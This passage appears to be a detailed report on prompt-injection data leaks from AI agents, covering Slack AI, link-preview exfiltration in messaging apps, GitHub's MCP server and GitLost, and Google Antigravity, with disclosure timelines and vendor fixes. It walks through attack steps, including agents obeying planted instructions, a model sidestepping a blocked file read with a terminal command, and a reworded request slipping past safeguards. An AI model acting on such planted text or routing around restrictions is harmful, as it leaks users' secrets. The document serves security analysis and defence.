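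This attack was harder than the ChatGPT leaks through automatically loaded images because the victim had to click and the attacker needed an account in the victim's workspace. That limited it to colleagues, contractors and anyone who had taken over one of their accounts. PromptArmor anticipated this objection by pointing to earlier leaks through Slack at Disney, Uber, Electronic Arts and Twitter. It argued that companies already had a problem with insiders, and that Slack AI gave insiders a way to reach channels they could not open in Slack.

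### Six days from report to publication

PromptArmor published this timeline of its exchange with Slack:

- **14 August 2024:** PromptArmor reports the flaw. On the same day, Slack extends Slack AI to uploaded files.
- **15 August:** Slack asks for more information. PromptArmor sends more videos and screenshots and says that it intends to publish, because of the severity of the flaw and the change to files.
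- **16 August:** Slack asks another question, and PromptArmor answers it.
- **19 August:** Slack replies that it has reviewed the evidence and found it insufficient.
- **20 August:** PromptArmor publishes.

Slack replied on 19 August that the information requested in PromptArmor's first video had been posted in a public channel. It said that all members of a workspace can search and view messages in public channels, whether or not they have joined them, and called this "intended behavior".

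Slack's reply described access control correctly. The developer had permission to read both messages, the attacker had permission to post in a public channel, and Slack never showed anyone a message they were not allowed to see. But PromptArmor's complaint was that text from a public channel could make the assistant send out the contents of a private one, not that public messages were searchable. A person who finds the attacker's message in a search can ignore it, but Slack AI might follow its instructions while the developer's private messages are in the same context window. The search permission was the same in both cases, but Slack had given it a new consequence by adding the assistant.

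Slack may also have misread the evidence. In PromptArmor's account, the key was in a private channel, and the public channel held only the attacker's instructions. Slack wrote that the public channel was visible in the answer's citation, which fits the second demonstration better than the first. PromptArmor did not specify which demonstration the first video recorded. A reviewer may well have seen a citation to a public channel, assumed the requested information came from there, and concluded that nothing private had leaked. If so, the unreliable citations misled Slack's own staff as well.

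Willison thought the reply showed that Slack did not yet understand the nature or severity of the problem. PromptArmor was kinder, praising the security team for answering quickly and trying to understand the report. It blamed the reply on how new prompt injection was to the whole industry.

Six days is a short time for a company to investigate a new type of flaw, and publication gave attackers the method while it still worked. PromptArmor justified publishing by saying that customers needed to know so that they could switch off the file feature. That is a reasonable argument for warning them about files, but a weaker one for publishing the full wording of an attack that used ordinary messages, which the file setting did not affect. But Slack had just said that it saw no flaw to fix, so waiting longer might have achieved nothing.

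### Slack's patch and its account of the flaw

Slack changed course within a day. In a notice dated 21 August, the company said it had deployed a patch on 20 August and had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data (Slack, 2024). It said that "under very limited and specific circumstances", someone with an account in the same workspace could "phish users for certain data".

The notice begins with the researcher's blog post of 20 August and does not mention the private report of 14 August or Slack's refusal. A customer who read only the notice would probably think Slack learned of the flaw from the blog post and fixed it the same day.

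A Salesforce spokesperson gave the trade press nearly the same statement, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*. The company did not name PromptArmor or directly confirm that it had patched the flaw PromptArmor described, although the date of the blog post leaves little doubt that it had. Slack sent another publication a differently worded statement, quoted in ITPro's *Hackers could dupe Slack's AI features to expose private channel messages*, which referred to an attacker tricking a colleague into sharing sensitive data "by crafting a phishing link". Slack added that it would notify affected customers if it later found unauthorized access.

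The word "phishing" is accurate for the second demonstration but misleading for the first. In ordinary phishing, victims type a secret into a fake page. In PromptArmor's main demonstration, the developer didn't type in the key. Slack AI had already put it in the link, and clicking the link sent it to the attacker. Slack's wording emphasizes the attacker's trick and the victim's mistake but omits Slack AI's role.

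The claim about limited circumstances is fairer. The attacker needed an account in the workspace, and the victim had to ask a matching question and click a link. How limiting these conditions are depends on the size of the workspace. They rule out nearly everyone in a firm of ten people, but the account requirement excludes far fewer potential attackers in a company with tens of thousands of employees and contractors.

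Slack did not explain what it had changed. The notice contains no technical description or CVE number, and outsiders cannot examine a change made on Slack's own servers. *Slack AI Agent Security Risks*, a later assessment by the security vendor Adversa AI, provides some indirect evidence. It describes the leak through links as having worked before the patch, but it also describes Slack AI as still displaying clickable links and drawing on every channel the user can access, without sanitizing individual messages. If that is right, Slack blocked or limited the leak but continued to mix public and private text, which had made the attack possible.

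### The claim about uploaded files

From 14 August, Slack AI could also use uploaded files and connected Google Drive documents in its answers. PromptArmor warned that an attacker might therefore no longer need a Slack account. An outsider could hide instructions in white text in a PDF, and an employee who didn't notice them could download the file and upload it to Slack.

PromptArmor finished its testing before the new feature arrived. It stated openly that it had not tested the file attack, but called it highly likely to work. That was a sensible prediction, and a year later Zenity Labs got a similar attack to work on ChatGPT. That result is not evidence about Slack AI in August 2024, especially after the patch. ITPro reported the file attack without mentioning that nobody had tested it, so some readers would have missed that it was a prediction.

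Whether the attack worked through files matters because Slack's description of the severity assumed the attacker had an account. If a PDF containing malicious instructions was enough, anyone who could email an employee might have been able to carry out the attack. SC Media asked Salesforce specifically about files and received no answer to that question. Slack's notice does not mention files, so the public record does not show whether the patch covered them.

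### Who could have stopped it

Slack had by far the most control. It ran the platform where the attacker posted, chose which messages went to the model, and displayed the answer. It could have told the model which messages came from channels the user had never joined, or excluded those messages from answers that drew on private ones.

Slack could also have checked the link. The model had just assembled the address with the key inside, so the full address did not appear in any message in the workspace. If Slack AI had been allowed to display only links found word for word in a retrieved message, the main demonstration would have failed. The second would still have worked, because the attacker's message could supply the complete link. OpenAI adopted a similar idea for ChatGPT in 2026, when it began comparing addresses with those its crawler had already recorded.

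The company that trained the model could have made it less likely to follow planted instructions. Neither PromptArmor nor Slack named that company, and PromptArmor's timeline lists contact only with Slack. The supplier had a limited duty. Adversa AI describes the model as working in a closed environment, without a browser or the ability to run code. The model could therefore write the harmful link but not open it, and its only information about each message's origin was what Slack's software included in the prompt.

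The only relevant control workspace administrators had was a setting that stopped Slack AI from reading files. PromptArmor advised them to use it until Slack had resolved the problem. The setting would have reduced the untested risk of malicious instructions in files, but it would not have stopped the attack PromptArmor tested, which didn't rely on files. Administrators could hardly have been expected to foresee the flaw when Slack's own security team had videos of the attack and still judged the evidence insufficient.

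The developer could have noticed something was wrong before clicking, because hovering over the link revealed an unfamiliar address containing the API key. But the link appeared in an assistant that the employer had approved, in answer to the developer's own question and next to a citation of the developer's own message. Requests to log in again are also routine in office work. It would be unreasonable to make users' caution the main defense, and Slack's patch did not rely on it. Slack's notice did not ask users or administrators to do anything.

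### When the messaging app opens the link itself

The victim of the Slack AI attack had to click a link. Link previews remove that step when an agent posts its answers in a messaging app, because the app fetches the link automatically, which developers call "unfurling". This is fairly harmless when a person pastes a link, because that person chose the address, but an attacker's text may have shaped a link that an agent writes.

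Rehberger had described this risk in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, a post on Embrace The Red that Willison linked to on 21 August 2024, the day of Slack's notice. According to the post, Slack previews links by default, even in messages from apps, and turning previews off requires two settings on each message, one for links and one for media.

Anthropic left those settings out of one of the example servers it released when it introduced MCP. The server let an agent read and post Slack messages, and an administrator could restrict it to a single private channel. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* showed that letting an agent post without supervision was unsafe even with that restriction. In one demonstration, a developer asked Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyze a file with hidden instructions. The agent read a secret key from the developer's computer and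 posted it to Slack inside a link. Slack's preview software then requested the link from the attacker's server.

Rehberger reported the leak to Anthropic on 27 May 2025. Two days later Anthropic archived the server, so the code stayed available but was no longer maintained. Rehberger could not tell whether his report had prompted this. Anthropic agreed to publication but planned no patch, although people were still downloading the server more than 14,000 times a week. Rehberger published the two missing lines so users could add them.

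As far as Rehberger could tell, Anthropic did not issue a CVE. The security company VulnCheck assigned one instead. NVD's *CVE-2025-34072 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, gives VulnCheck's severity score of 9.3 out of 10, while Rehberger had scored the flaw at 7.5. Users of the abandoned server got a warning and a repair from two outside parties.

### PromptArmor's test of link previews

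In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* examined the same problem across messaging apps, focusing on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own machines. When someone talks to OpenClaw through Telegram, one company's app fetches a link written by another developer's agent.

PromptArmor also set up a public test site. People could ask their own agents to post a link to it, see whether a preview request arrived, and report which agent and app they had used. They could also report combinations that produced no request. PromptArmor published the results as charts, and other outlets listed some of them:

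| Messaging app | Agent | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | OpenClaw | Leaks by default | PromptArmor |
| Discord | OpenClaw | Can leak | The Hacker News |
| Microsoft Teams | Agents built with Copilot Studio | Can leak | Apostol |
| Slack | Certain bots | Can leak | Apostol |
| Slack | Claude | No unsafe preview | SoftwareSeni |
| WhatsApp | OpenClaw | No unsafe preview | SoftwareSeni |
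| Signal | OpenClaw, run in a Docker container | No unsafe preview | SoftwareSeni |

The unsafe results are stronger evidence than the safe ones. A request in the server's log proves that an app fetched the link, although PromptArmor relied on the tester to identify the agent. A report that no request arrived reflects one person's settings on one day, and another user of the same app and agent might have previews turned on. Slack had both safe and unsafe results, which fits Rehberger's earlier finding that each app's developer decides whether Slack previews its messages.

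PromptArmor divided responsibility between messaging companies and agent developers. It wanted messaging companies to let developers control link previews, preferably for each chat or channel, and developers to use that control or pass the choice to users. Apostol reported in *AI Agents Leak Data via Messaging App Link Previews* that PromptArmor put most of the responsibility on the messaging platforms. PromptArmor's own post divides it more evenly, and its main example suggests more responsibility for the agent developers. Telegram already let an agent turn off previews, so OpenClaw's developers could have closed this route without any change by Telegram.

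OpenClaw's developers left the choice to the person running the agent, who can disable Telegram previews with one line in a configuration file. In August 2026, OpenClaw's *Telegram* documentation still listed previews as on by default. In Slack, OpenClaw keeps previews off unless the operator enables them. The developers may have had a reason for treating the apps differently, but the Slack setting shows that a safe default was practical. Microsoft makes both Teams, the messaging app, and Copilot Studio, the tool for building agents, so it can coordinate the two itself.

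PromptArmor's post does not include a disclosure timeline or any reply from Telegram or OpenClaw. In March 2026, CNCERT, China's national computer emergency team, issued a broader official warning that criticized OpenClaw's "inherently weak default security configurations". The Hacker News (2026) reported on the warning and listed precautions, which included isolating the agent in a container, keeping it updated and not storing passwords in plain text. The list did not include turning off link previews, so an operator could follow all of that advice and still have Telegram fetch every link the agent wrote.

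## GitHub: private code leaked through public issues, 2025–2026

An agent that works on GitHub can leak private data without a picture or a link, because it can publish the data on GitHub itself. In May 2025, the Zurich security company Invariant Labs demonstrated such a leak through GitHub's official MCP server. GitHub then added several protections to the server. In July 2026, another security company, Noma Security, produced a similar leak from GitHub's own agent product, and developers still disagree about whether GitHub or its customer would be at fault.

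A repository holds a project's files and their history. Anyone can read a public repository and usually open an issue (a bug report or request) there, but only people with permission can read a private one. A pull request proposes a change to a repository's files, and in a public repository anyone can read it. People with push access can change the files directly.

### Invariant's demonstration

GitHub's MCP server lets an AI application read and change things on GitHub for its user. It does this with a token, a credential that carries some or all of the user's permissions. Invariant connected the server to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat application for personal computers, and ran it with Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the attack:

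1. The attacker opens an issue in the user's public repository, which contains a small Pacman game. The issue asks for more information about the game's author.
2. The user asks Claude to look at the repository's open issues.
3. Anthropic's model calls GitHub's server, which returns the issues, including the attacker's.
4. The model follows the attacker's instructions and asks the server for the contents of the user's private repositories. The token covers them, so the server returns them.
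5. The model puts what it has found into a pull request in the public repository. The server creates the pull request with the same token, and the attacker reads it.

The pull request revealed the names of private repositories, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Two companies and the user controlled the whole path. GitHub ran the platform where the attacker posted and supplied the server that fetched and published the private data. Anthropic made the model and the application. The user chose the token and approved the agent's actions. Willison noted in *GitHub MCP Exploited* that GitHub's server alone supplied all three parts of the lethal trifecta. Nobody had tampered with the server, so this was a different problem from a malicious MCP server.

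Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each tool call by default, so the user had a chance to stop Claude before it read the private repositories and another before it created the pull request. Invariant argued that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching, but gave no figures. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* noted that the MCP specification calls for a person to approve tool calls, but that checking every call becomes a burden when an agent makes many of them.

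An attentive user could have caught this attack when the agent asked to open private files, because it had no obvious reason to do so while reviewing bug reports for a Pacman game. The last request, to create a pull request, would have been easier to miss, because pull requests normally follow from work on a bug report and the user would have had to read the contents to see anything wrong. A user who chooses "Always Allow" loses both chances to catch the attack, and that option is in Anthropic's application, not GitHub's.

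### Invariant's architectural disclaimer

Invariant called the leak a critical vulnerability, but also wrote that it was "not a flaw in the GitHub MCP server code itself". The server had only done what the token allowed. In Invariant's view, the problem was how an agent combines trusted tools with text from strangers, and GitHub alone could not solve it by changing the server. This is an architectural disclaimer, though it came from Invariant, which found the leak, rather than from a vendor. Invariant's post contains no reply from GitHub or Anthropic and no date on which it informed either company.

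A good argument for the disclaimer is that the server cannot determine whether the user wanted a private file or a stranger's issue prompted the request. Many developers have legitimate reasons to work on a public and a private repository together. The server also has no access to what an agent has read through other companies' tools.

But in this demonstration there were no other tools. GitHub's server delivered the attacker's issue and the private data, and created the public pull request. GitHub could have blocked issues from strangers, or blocked writing to a public repository after reading a private one. Either measure would have had drawbacks for users, but GitHub could have taken it alone. Invariant's claim that GitHub could not fix the problem alone was therefore too strong for this attack, though it was more accurate for agents with many connectors.

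Invariant also wrote that the problem affected any agent using the server, whatever its model, though its experiments focused on Claude Desktop. The server gave every agent the same opportunity to leak data, but models differ in how often they follow planted text, so one demonstration cannot show how often the attack would work on other models.

### One repository per session

Invariant recommended limiting agents to one repository per session. It offered a product called Guardrails, which checks calls between the agent and the server and blocks any call that names a different repository or owner from earlier calls. With this rule in place, Claude could still have read the attacker's issue in the Pacman repository, but its next call, to a private repository, would have failed.

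The rule is simple to enforce and does not depend on the model recognizing an attack. However, it is inconvenient for anyone whose task involves two repositories, and it covers only GitHub. An agent connected to the user's email could still copy a message into the Pacman repository without accessing a second one.

Invariant's post promoted its Guardrails product, its MCP-scan scanner and an early access program for new customers, so the claim that GitHub could not fix the problem helped Invariant's sales. GitHub could have built the same rule into its server, which receives the repository's name in each of these calls. Users could also have limited the token to the public repository, which required no extra product, and the server would then have refused to open the private ones. Invariant agreed that such tokens offer some protection but considered them too rigid. DevClass noted that products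 like Invariant's were not a complete fix either.

### GitHub's changes to the server

In August 2025 GitHub began scanning agents' calls to public repositories made through its hosted version of the server. If a call contains a secret such as an access key, the server blocks it by default, though the user can usually override the block. GitHub described the scan as a defense against prompt injection and made it free for all customers. It also warned that the scan would not stop leaks of other data. The scan would have let Invariant's pull request through, because it does not look for data such as salaries.

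In December 2025 GitHub made two further changes. One was that the server now cleans incoming issues and pull requests by default, removing invisible characters, unsafe HTML and hidden text in code blocks. This makes it harder to show the model text that a human reader cannot see. But the cleaning does not remove ordinary text, which is what Invariant used in its issue.

The other change was lockdown mode, which filters content by whether its author has push access to the repository. When an agent tries to read an issue or pull request in a public repository, the server checks the author's access and returns an error if the author lacks it. The server also leaves comments and reviews by people without push access out of longer discussions. Lockdown mode does not affect private repositories.

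A developer had already proposed a filter like this by the time DevClass reported on Invariant's attack. DevClass called the idea crude because it would hide many useful contributions. The objection is fair because projects accept public issues mainly to hear from outsiders, and an agent in lockdown mode cannot read their bug reports.

| GitHub's change | Date | On by default? | Effect on Invariant's attack |
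|---|---|---|---|
| Scan for secrets | August 2025 | Yes, on the hosted server | None, because the leaked data contained no access keys |
| Cleaning of hidden text | December 2025 | Yes | None, because the planted text was visible |
| Lockdown mode | December 2025 | No | Blocks the issue if the filter covers the way the agent reads it |

Lockdown mode is the only one of these changes aimed at the central problem, and users have to turn it on. Even then, its original coverage may have been incomplete. Invariant's agent found the attacker's text by listing the repository's issues. In its December announcement, GitHub named the operations that open a single issue or read its comments, but not the one that lists issues. GitHub's later documentation for its workflow product describes the filter more broadly, as covering issues, pull requests, comments and discussions.

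### Gaps in lockdown mode

Lockdown mode treats content from anyone with push access as trusted. An attacker can still plant instructions by taking over a contributor's account, and a contributor can unknowingly add them by pasting in text from elsewhere. The mode also doesn't filter web pages, emails or other material that reaches the agent through other tools.

Lockdown mode can also block too much. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes an August 2026 test on the public repository of GitHub's own MCP server. With lockdown mode on, the tester could not read an outsider's issue, as expected, but also could not read an issue by someone who probably had push access. The tester's token lacked permission to look up other people's access rights, so the server could not complete its check and returned an error.

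Refusing when a check fails is safer, but the tester concluded that lockdown mode is barely usable for reading repositories where the user is not a collaborator. A developer who uses an agent to study other people's projects would probably leave lockdown mode off, even though those projects are full of text written by strangers.

In June 2026 an ordinary programming mistake in lockdown mode became public. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-48529* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, when several people shared one copy of the MCP server, it ran everyone's lockdown checks with the credentials of the first person who logged in. Whether an agent could see an issue might therefore depend on what a different user had permission to look up.

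The flaw affected only servers with lockdown mode turned on, from version 0.22.0 until the fix in 1.1.2. GitLab lists it as medium severity (6 out of 10), and GitHub published its own advisory. Customers had no such notice for the leak that lockdown mode was meant to prevent, because Invariant's attack didn't depend on a faulty version that a later one fixed.

### GitLost

In 2025 GitHub supplied the server and Anthropic the agent. In February 2026 GitHub released an early version of its own agent product, GitHub Agentic Workflows. A customer describes a task in plain English, such as sorting new issues or updating documentation. The product turns the description into a job for GitHub Actions, GitHub's system for running automatic tasks, and an AI agent does the job whenever a chosen event occurs. The agent can run on another company's model, but GitHub supplies nearly everything else.

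Sasi Levi, the research lead at Noma, tested what happens when this agent reads text it should not trust. Levi, in *GitLost*, described a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue to a person. The agent read the issue, could read other repositories in the same organization, including private ones, and could post a comment in reply. The attack took five steps:

1. The attacker opens an issue in a public repository. It resembles a message from a sales executive after a customer meeting, with a list of open questions.
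2. One question asks for the contents of a file in a private repository.
3. The organization assigns the issue, and GitHub Actions starts the agent.
4. The agent treats the questions as its task. It uses GitHub's MCP server to fetch the file.
5. The agent drafts a reply with the file's contents, and GitHub's software posts it as a public comment.

Noma used its own repositories, and the private file was a README (a short project description) with almost nothing in it. mcp.directory's *GitLost* reproduces the configuration, which specified Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) names Copilot instead, but the configuration is better evidence.

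GitHub's safeguards had stopped earlier versions of the attack, so Levi tried variations until one worked. Levi reported that the decisive change was adding a common linking word at the start of the request for the private file. The model then treated the request as part of the job it was already doing. Accounts differ on which safeguard failed. According to Expert Insights, it was the model's refusal, while according to mcp.directory, it was a later scan of the agent's output. Because a model's answers vary between runs, measuring the word's effect would take repeated trials with and without it. The public comment does prove that the combined safeguards could fail.

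### GitHub's threat model and the missing control

In March 2026, about four months before Noma's post, GitHub had published a threat model for the product, describing the attacks its designers expected. GitHub's *Under the hood* assumes that an agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't, and that it will "abuse legitimate channels to perform unwanted actions". It also warns that an agent under an attacker's influence could hide stolen credentials in public issues, pull requests and comments.

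The design isolates the agent so that a misled model can do only limited damage. The agent runs in a container, a closed-off part of the machine, and does not hold the credentials for GitHub or the model. A firewall restricts which internet addresses it can contact. The agent can only propose changes, and separate software checks each proposal before carrying it out. In Noma's test, none of these protections stopped the leak.

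| Protection | What it restricts | Why the file still got out |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | Changes to repositories | The attack only needed to read the private one |
| Firewall | Contact with outside servers | The data left through a comment on GitHub |
| Limits on proposed changes | The type and number of changes | The workflow allowed one comment, which was enough |
| Removal of secrets | Access keys and similar text | The file contained ordinary text |
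| Safeguards against planted instructions | Suspicious requests and output | A small change in wording got past them |

Most of these controls address other dangers, such as credential theft from coding agents. None stopped the agent from copying text from a private repository into a public comment.

GitHub knew about this gap. Before Noma published, GitHub's research group, GitHub Next, had described a further protection in *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering*. Integrity filtering decides which text an agent may see, based on who wrote it or whether a trusted person has approved it. The group acknowledged in the post that the filter "cannot prevent leaks across repos". GitHub's software already tracked where private data went, but did not yet stop it from reaching public places.

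The post also explains the rule that would have stopped the leak. Each private repository has a secrecy tag. An agent carries the tags of every private repository it may read, and it may write only to places that have all of those tags. In Noma's test, the agent carried the private repository's tag. A public comment has no secrecy tags, so the rule would have blocked the comment however the attacker had worded the issue.

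Applied strictly, the rule would stop an agent with access to any private repository from posting any public comment, even a harmless one. Customers would have to give the agent less access or have a person approve exceptions. The rule also weakens Invariant's earlier claim that GitHub alone could not fix such leaks. Invariant had said the fix belonged in the agent system, which GitHub itself supplies in Agentic Workflows.

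### Whether any stranger could have done it

Noma said an attacker needed no access or credentials, only the ability to open an issue. Whether that is enough depends on how the workflow filters its input. According to GitHub's *Example*, a page in the product's documentation, every public repository by default admits only text from owners, members and collaborators, along with certain other trusted material, so a stranger's issue should not get through. Customers can loosen this filter, and GitHub's example does so to let the agent read issues from outside contributors.

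The configuration on mcp.directory refers to the threshold but does not show its value, and the article does not establish whether the account that posted the issue counted as trusted. Because Noma owned both repositories, the test on its own is better evidence of what the agent does after reading an issue than of whether a complete stranger's issue would reach it.

Many organizations, however, would have good reason to let their agents read text from strangers. An agent that sorts public bug reports is of little use if it can read only reports from colleagues. GitHub's documentation on lockdown mode lists this task among the safe reasons to leave the mode off, provided the workflow has suitable controls. The page mainly describes agents that label, sort or plan work on issues. Noma's agent could also write a free-text reply, which allowed the data to leak.

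### GitHub's response since July 2026

Noma reported the problem to GitHub before publishing and, according to SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026), published with GitHub's knowledge. Noma thought a code change could not solve the problem and proposed a note in the documentation warning customers about sharing keys between repositories. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub had not added the note and did not answer questions from the technology news site The Register. mcp.directory found no CVE, code fix or public statement.

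A later article, *GitLost* (Callahan, 2026), contradicts part of this account by reporting that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration. The article appears to be machine-written and does not quote the new text, so it is weak evidence that GitHub accepted Noma's proposal.

GitHub made the product generally available on 28 October 2026. *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the release included "enclaves designed to prevent data leaks in workflows that span several repositories". These enclaves are the closest thing to a fix on record. However, Rojas took the description from other coverage and did not explain how the enclaves work, whether they are on by default or whether GitHub built them because of Noma's report.

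Customers can also require a person to review a proposed change before GitHub's software makes it. A careful reviewer might have noticed the private file in Noma's comment, but this again relies on someone reading every reply. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) found that the standard protections do not cover workflows with direct write permission or custom jobs, so safety still depends on each customer's settings. On the project's main page, *gh aw*, GitHub asks workflow authors to review permissions, tools and network access, and tells them to use the product "at your own risk".

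### A flaw in the product or a customer's mistake

The best argument for calling GitLost a misconfiguration is that a workflow cannot read other repositories by default, as GitHub's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Someone has to create a token that covers them and add it to the workflow. Several developers made this point in the discussion under Noma's test issue, and one quoted GitHub's advice to give a workflow access to as few repositories as possible. A commenter on the technology forum Hacker News compared the setup to an automatic job that holds passwords but runs code submitted by strangers, which developers have long known not to build.

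GitHub's stated design goal also supports this view. Its *Security Architecture* considers an attacker who takes control of a component and makes it behave arbitrarily "within the privileges granted to them". Noma had granted the agent permission to read the private file and post a public comment. If Noma had used a narrower token, the agent could not have read the file, whatever the issue contained.

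The opposing argument is that GitHub sold the product for use in this kind of environment. In *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos*, Levi described the agent as "a credentialed actor" that can read repositories the attacker cannot. The attacker only has to get the agent to read a public issue, without breaking into a server or stealing a password.

GitHub also advertised using the product across several repositories. When GitHub (2026) opened it to the public on 11 June, 25 days before Noma's post, it called the design "security-first". The announcement quoted a manager at the car retailer Carvana, who praised the product for changes that span multiple repositories and said its built-in controls gave the company confidence. A customer could reasonably have concluded that the controls were meant for workflows with broad access.

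Noma created its own token for the test, but this is a weaker objection than it first appears. As mcp.directory argues, researchers have to set up the conditions they want to test, and the important question is how many real organizations have a similar setup. Some probably do, because one token for a whole organization is more convenient than a separate token for each repository. Nobody has published a count, and Noma's test alone cannot show how many customers were exposed.

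The customer's token let the agent read the private file, and an administrator who gives such a token to an agent that answers public issues has made a serious mistake. But GitHub's software posted the file in public. GitHub had assumed from the start that an attacker might influence the agent, and it already tracked private data through the workflow, so it was much better placed than its customers to check whether a public comment contained that data.

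## Risks left with the person who configured the tool, 2025–2026

Developers who blamed GitLost on the customer pointed to the broad token the customer had created. Google and Anthropic have made a similar argument about AI agents that work on a user's own files. Both companies warned users that planted text could make the agent leak data, and both at first turned away researchers who reported such attacks. In November 2025, Google closed reports about its code editor, Antigravity, citing a list of known issues. A month earlier, Anthropic closed a report about file uploads from its assistant Claude as out of scope within an hour, then reversed that decision five days later. Attackers could get data out through sites that the vendors' default settings allowed, and users had little reason to check which sites those were.

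### The leak from Antigravity

Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025. It is a code editor with an AI agent that can write software, run commands on the developer's computer and test its work in a web browser. Within a week, PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* showed how a web page could make the agent steal access keys:

1. A developer wants to connect an application to a product from the software company Oracle, and gives the agent the address of a guide found online.
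2. The guide contains instructions in one-point type, too small to notice. They ask for samples of the developer's code and the keys to the developer's Amazon cloud account.
3. Google's model, Gemini, tries to open the file that holds the keys. The editor refuses, because the developer has put the file on a list of files to keep out of shared code.
4. The model prints the file with a terminal command instead, which the restriction does not cover.
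5. The model adds the keys and the code to a web address on webhook.site, and a second agent opens that address in the browser. The attacker reads the request in the site's log.

Oracle's name served only to lure the developer. Webhook.site is a legitimate testing service where anyone can create an address and see every request sent to it. Google had put it on the default list of sites the browser agent could visit. Google supplied the model, the editor, the browser agent and the list, and the developer supplied the guide's address.

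PromptArmor had accepted the settings that Google recommended during installation, which let the agent decide when a plan or command needed human approval. The developer also had to set up the browser tools, but PromptArmor reported three other leaks that did not require those tools.

Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* described two leaks that worked without the browser agent, one through the agent's tool for reading web addresses and the other through pictures in the chat, as in the early ChatGPT attacks. Rehberger also found that Antigravity never asked for approval before the agent used a tool from an MCP server. In one test, hidden instructions in a ticket from Linear, a project-tracking service, led to the takeover of the developer's computer. Attacks that made the agent run commands worked with both Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude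 Sonnet 4.5, so choosing another company's model was not a reliable defense.

Both data leaks were older than Antigravity, which was developed from the code of Windsurf, another AI editor. Google had licensed that code as part of a deal for which it paid about $2.4 billion. Rehberger had reported the leaks to Windsurf in May 2025, but it is unknown whether Google received his reports along with the code. Rehberger guessed that the release had surprised Google's security team.

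### What Google meant by a known issue

Researchers began reporting flaws on the day of the release. According to *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* (Willison, 2025), one of them reported the picture leak under the name P1njc70r, and Google called it intended behavior.

Adam Swanda reported a related flaw on 19 November. Antigravity's standing instructions told the model to obey text inside a special tag without mentioning it to the user, and Swanda found that a web page could include the same tag. Planted instructions worked every time with the tag and less often without it. According to Swanda's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025), Google replied the next day that the behavior was intended and linked to its list of known issues. Swanda thought the listed issue was slightly different but accepted that Google might want to treat all such attacks as one risk.

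*Forced Descent* (2025), by the security company Mindgard, preserves much of Google's list of known issues. In one entry, Google stated that planted text could make the agent leak files from the user's computer, and that the agent was cautious with sensitive files but "there's no enforcement". A second entry covered planted text that made the agent run commands. Reports of known issues did not qualify for a reward, because Google pays only for the first report of a flaw.

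A rule against paying twice is reasonable, since a bounty is meant to buy new information, but the list was narrower when Google first relied on it. According to Mindgard, the entry on data theft originally described the impact only in terms of Markdown images and links. On 25 November, after Google had closed both Swanda's report and one from Mindgard, Mindgard noticed that the entry also covered "tool invocation" and leaks "by other means". Google had not told Mindgard about the change.

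Mindgard's own report concerned a different flaw, which let a malicious project install a lasting backdoor even under the strictest settings. Google first closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it after Mindgard objected and passed it to the product team. This suggests that Google used its list of known issues partly to sort a large number of reports quickly, and that it misclassified some of them.

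The list probably did not cover PromptArmor's main demonstration. Willison understood the list to include attacks through the browser agent, but according to the text Mindgard copied, the browser agent was outside the article's scope. PromptArmor had not reported its findings to Google because, it said, Google already knew of the risk. Google therefore had no private warning before the method became public, and it never had to say whether it had meant to put webhook.site on the default list.

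Google marked Mindgard's ticket "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", but Rehberger reported that Google was working on fixes for the listed issues. The simplest explanation is that the bounty staff decided whether to pay and the product team decided what to fix. A researcher who saw only the ticket's status could easily have concluded that Google planned no fixes.

### Changes to Antigravity since the launch

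Google later added a sandbox that limits which files and network connections a terminal command can reach. DeepakNess reports in *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here* that it was available first on Macs and was off by default. With suitable limits, a sandbox could have stopped the terminal command in PromptArmor's attack from printing the keys.

Google also introduced a secure mode. In March 2026, *XSS in Firebase Studio (Awarded $7500, Deprecated)* (ndevtk, 2026) still cited the known-issues list, which invited reports about unwanted commands only from people who had turned automatic execution off. That rule puts the risk of looser settings on the user, although Google had recommended one at launch. But Google accepted responsibility when the strict setting failed. It paid a bounty for a way around secure mode that Pillar Security had found, and patched it 53 days after Pillar's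 report, according to CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google’s Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox*.

The picture leak was still there in June 2026. In *Faking the Pipeline*, Odson and Morris (2026) hid instructions in the title of an otherwise empty web page. The agent printed the computer's environment variables, settings that often include passwords, and then displayed a picture whose address contained a test key. The attack needed a user careless enough to tell the agent to do what the page said. Odson and Morris work with 0DIN, which runs a bounty program for AI flaws and sells security testing.

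Antigravity stopped and asked the user to approve a "visual debug token", but did not show the command or the attacker's address. The user agreed. Asking for permission offers little protection if the model that has been misled also writes the description of the proposed action.

Google released version 2.1.1 on 22 June, five days after that post. According to a reply in the Google developer forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?*, in strict mode the agent now asks before opening certain sensitive folders. The two folders named there hold editor settings and temporary files, so this change alone would not protect a password stored elsewhere.

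Antigravity 2.0 gave users much finer control. Google's *Getting Started with Google Antigravity* describes permissions for each project, including which web addresses, folders and MCP tools the agent may use. Users can also require review of every terminal command and attempt to open a file. In the guide's example, the browser agent asks for permission before it starts, which would have given PromptArmor's developer a chance to stop the leak.

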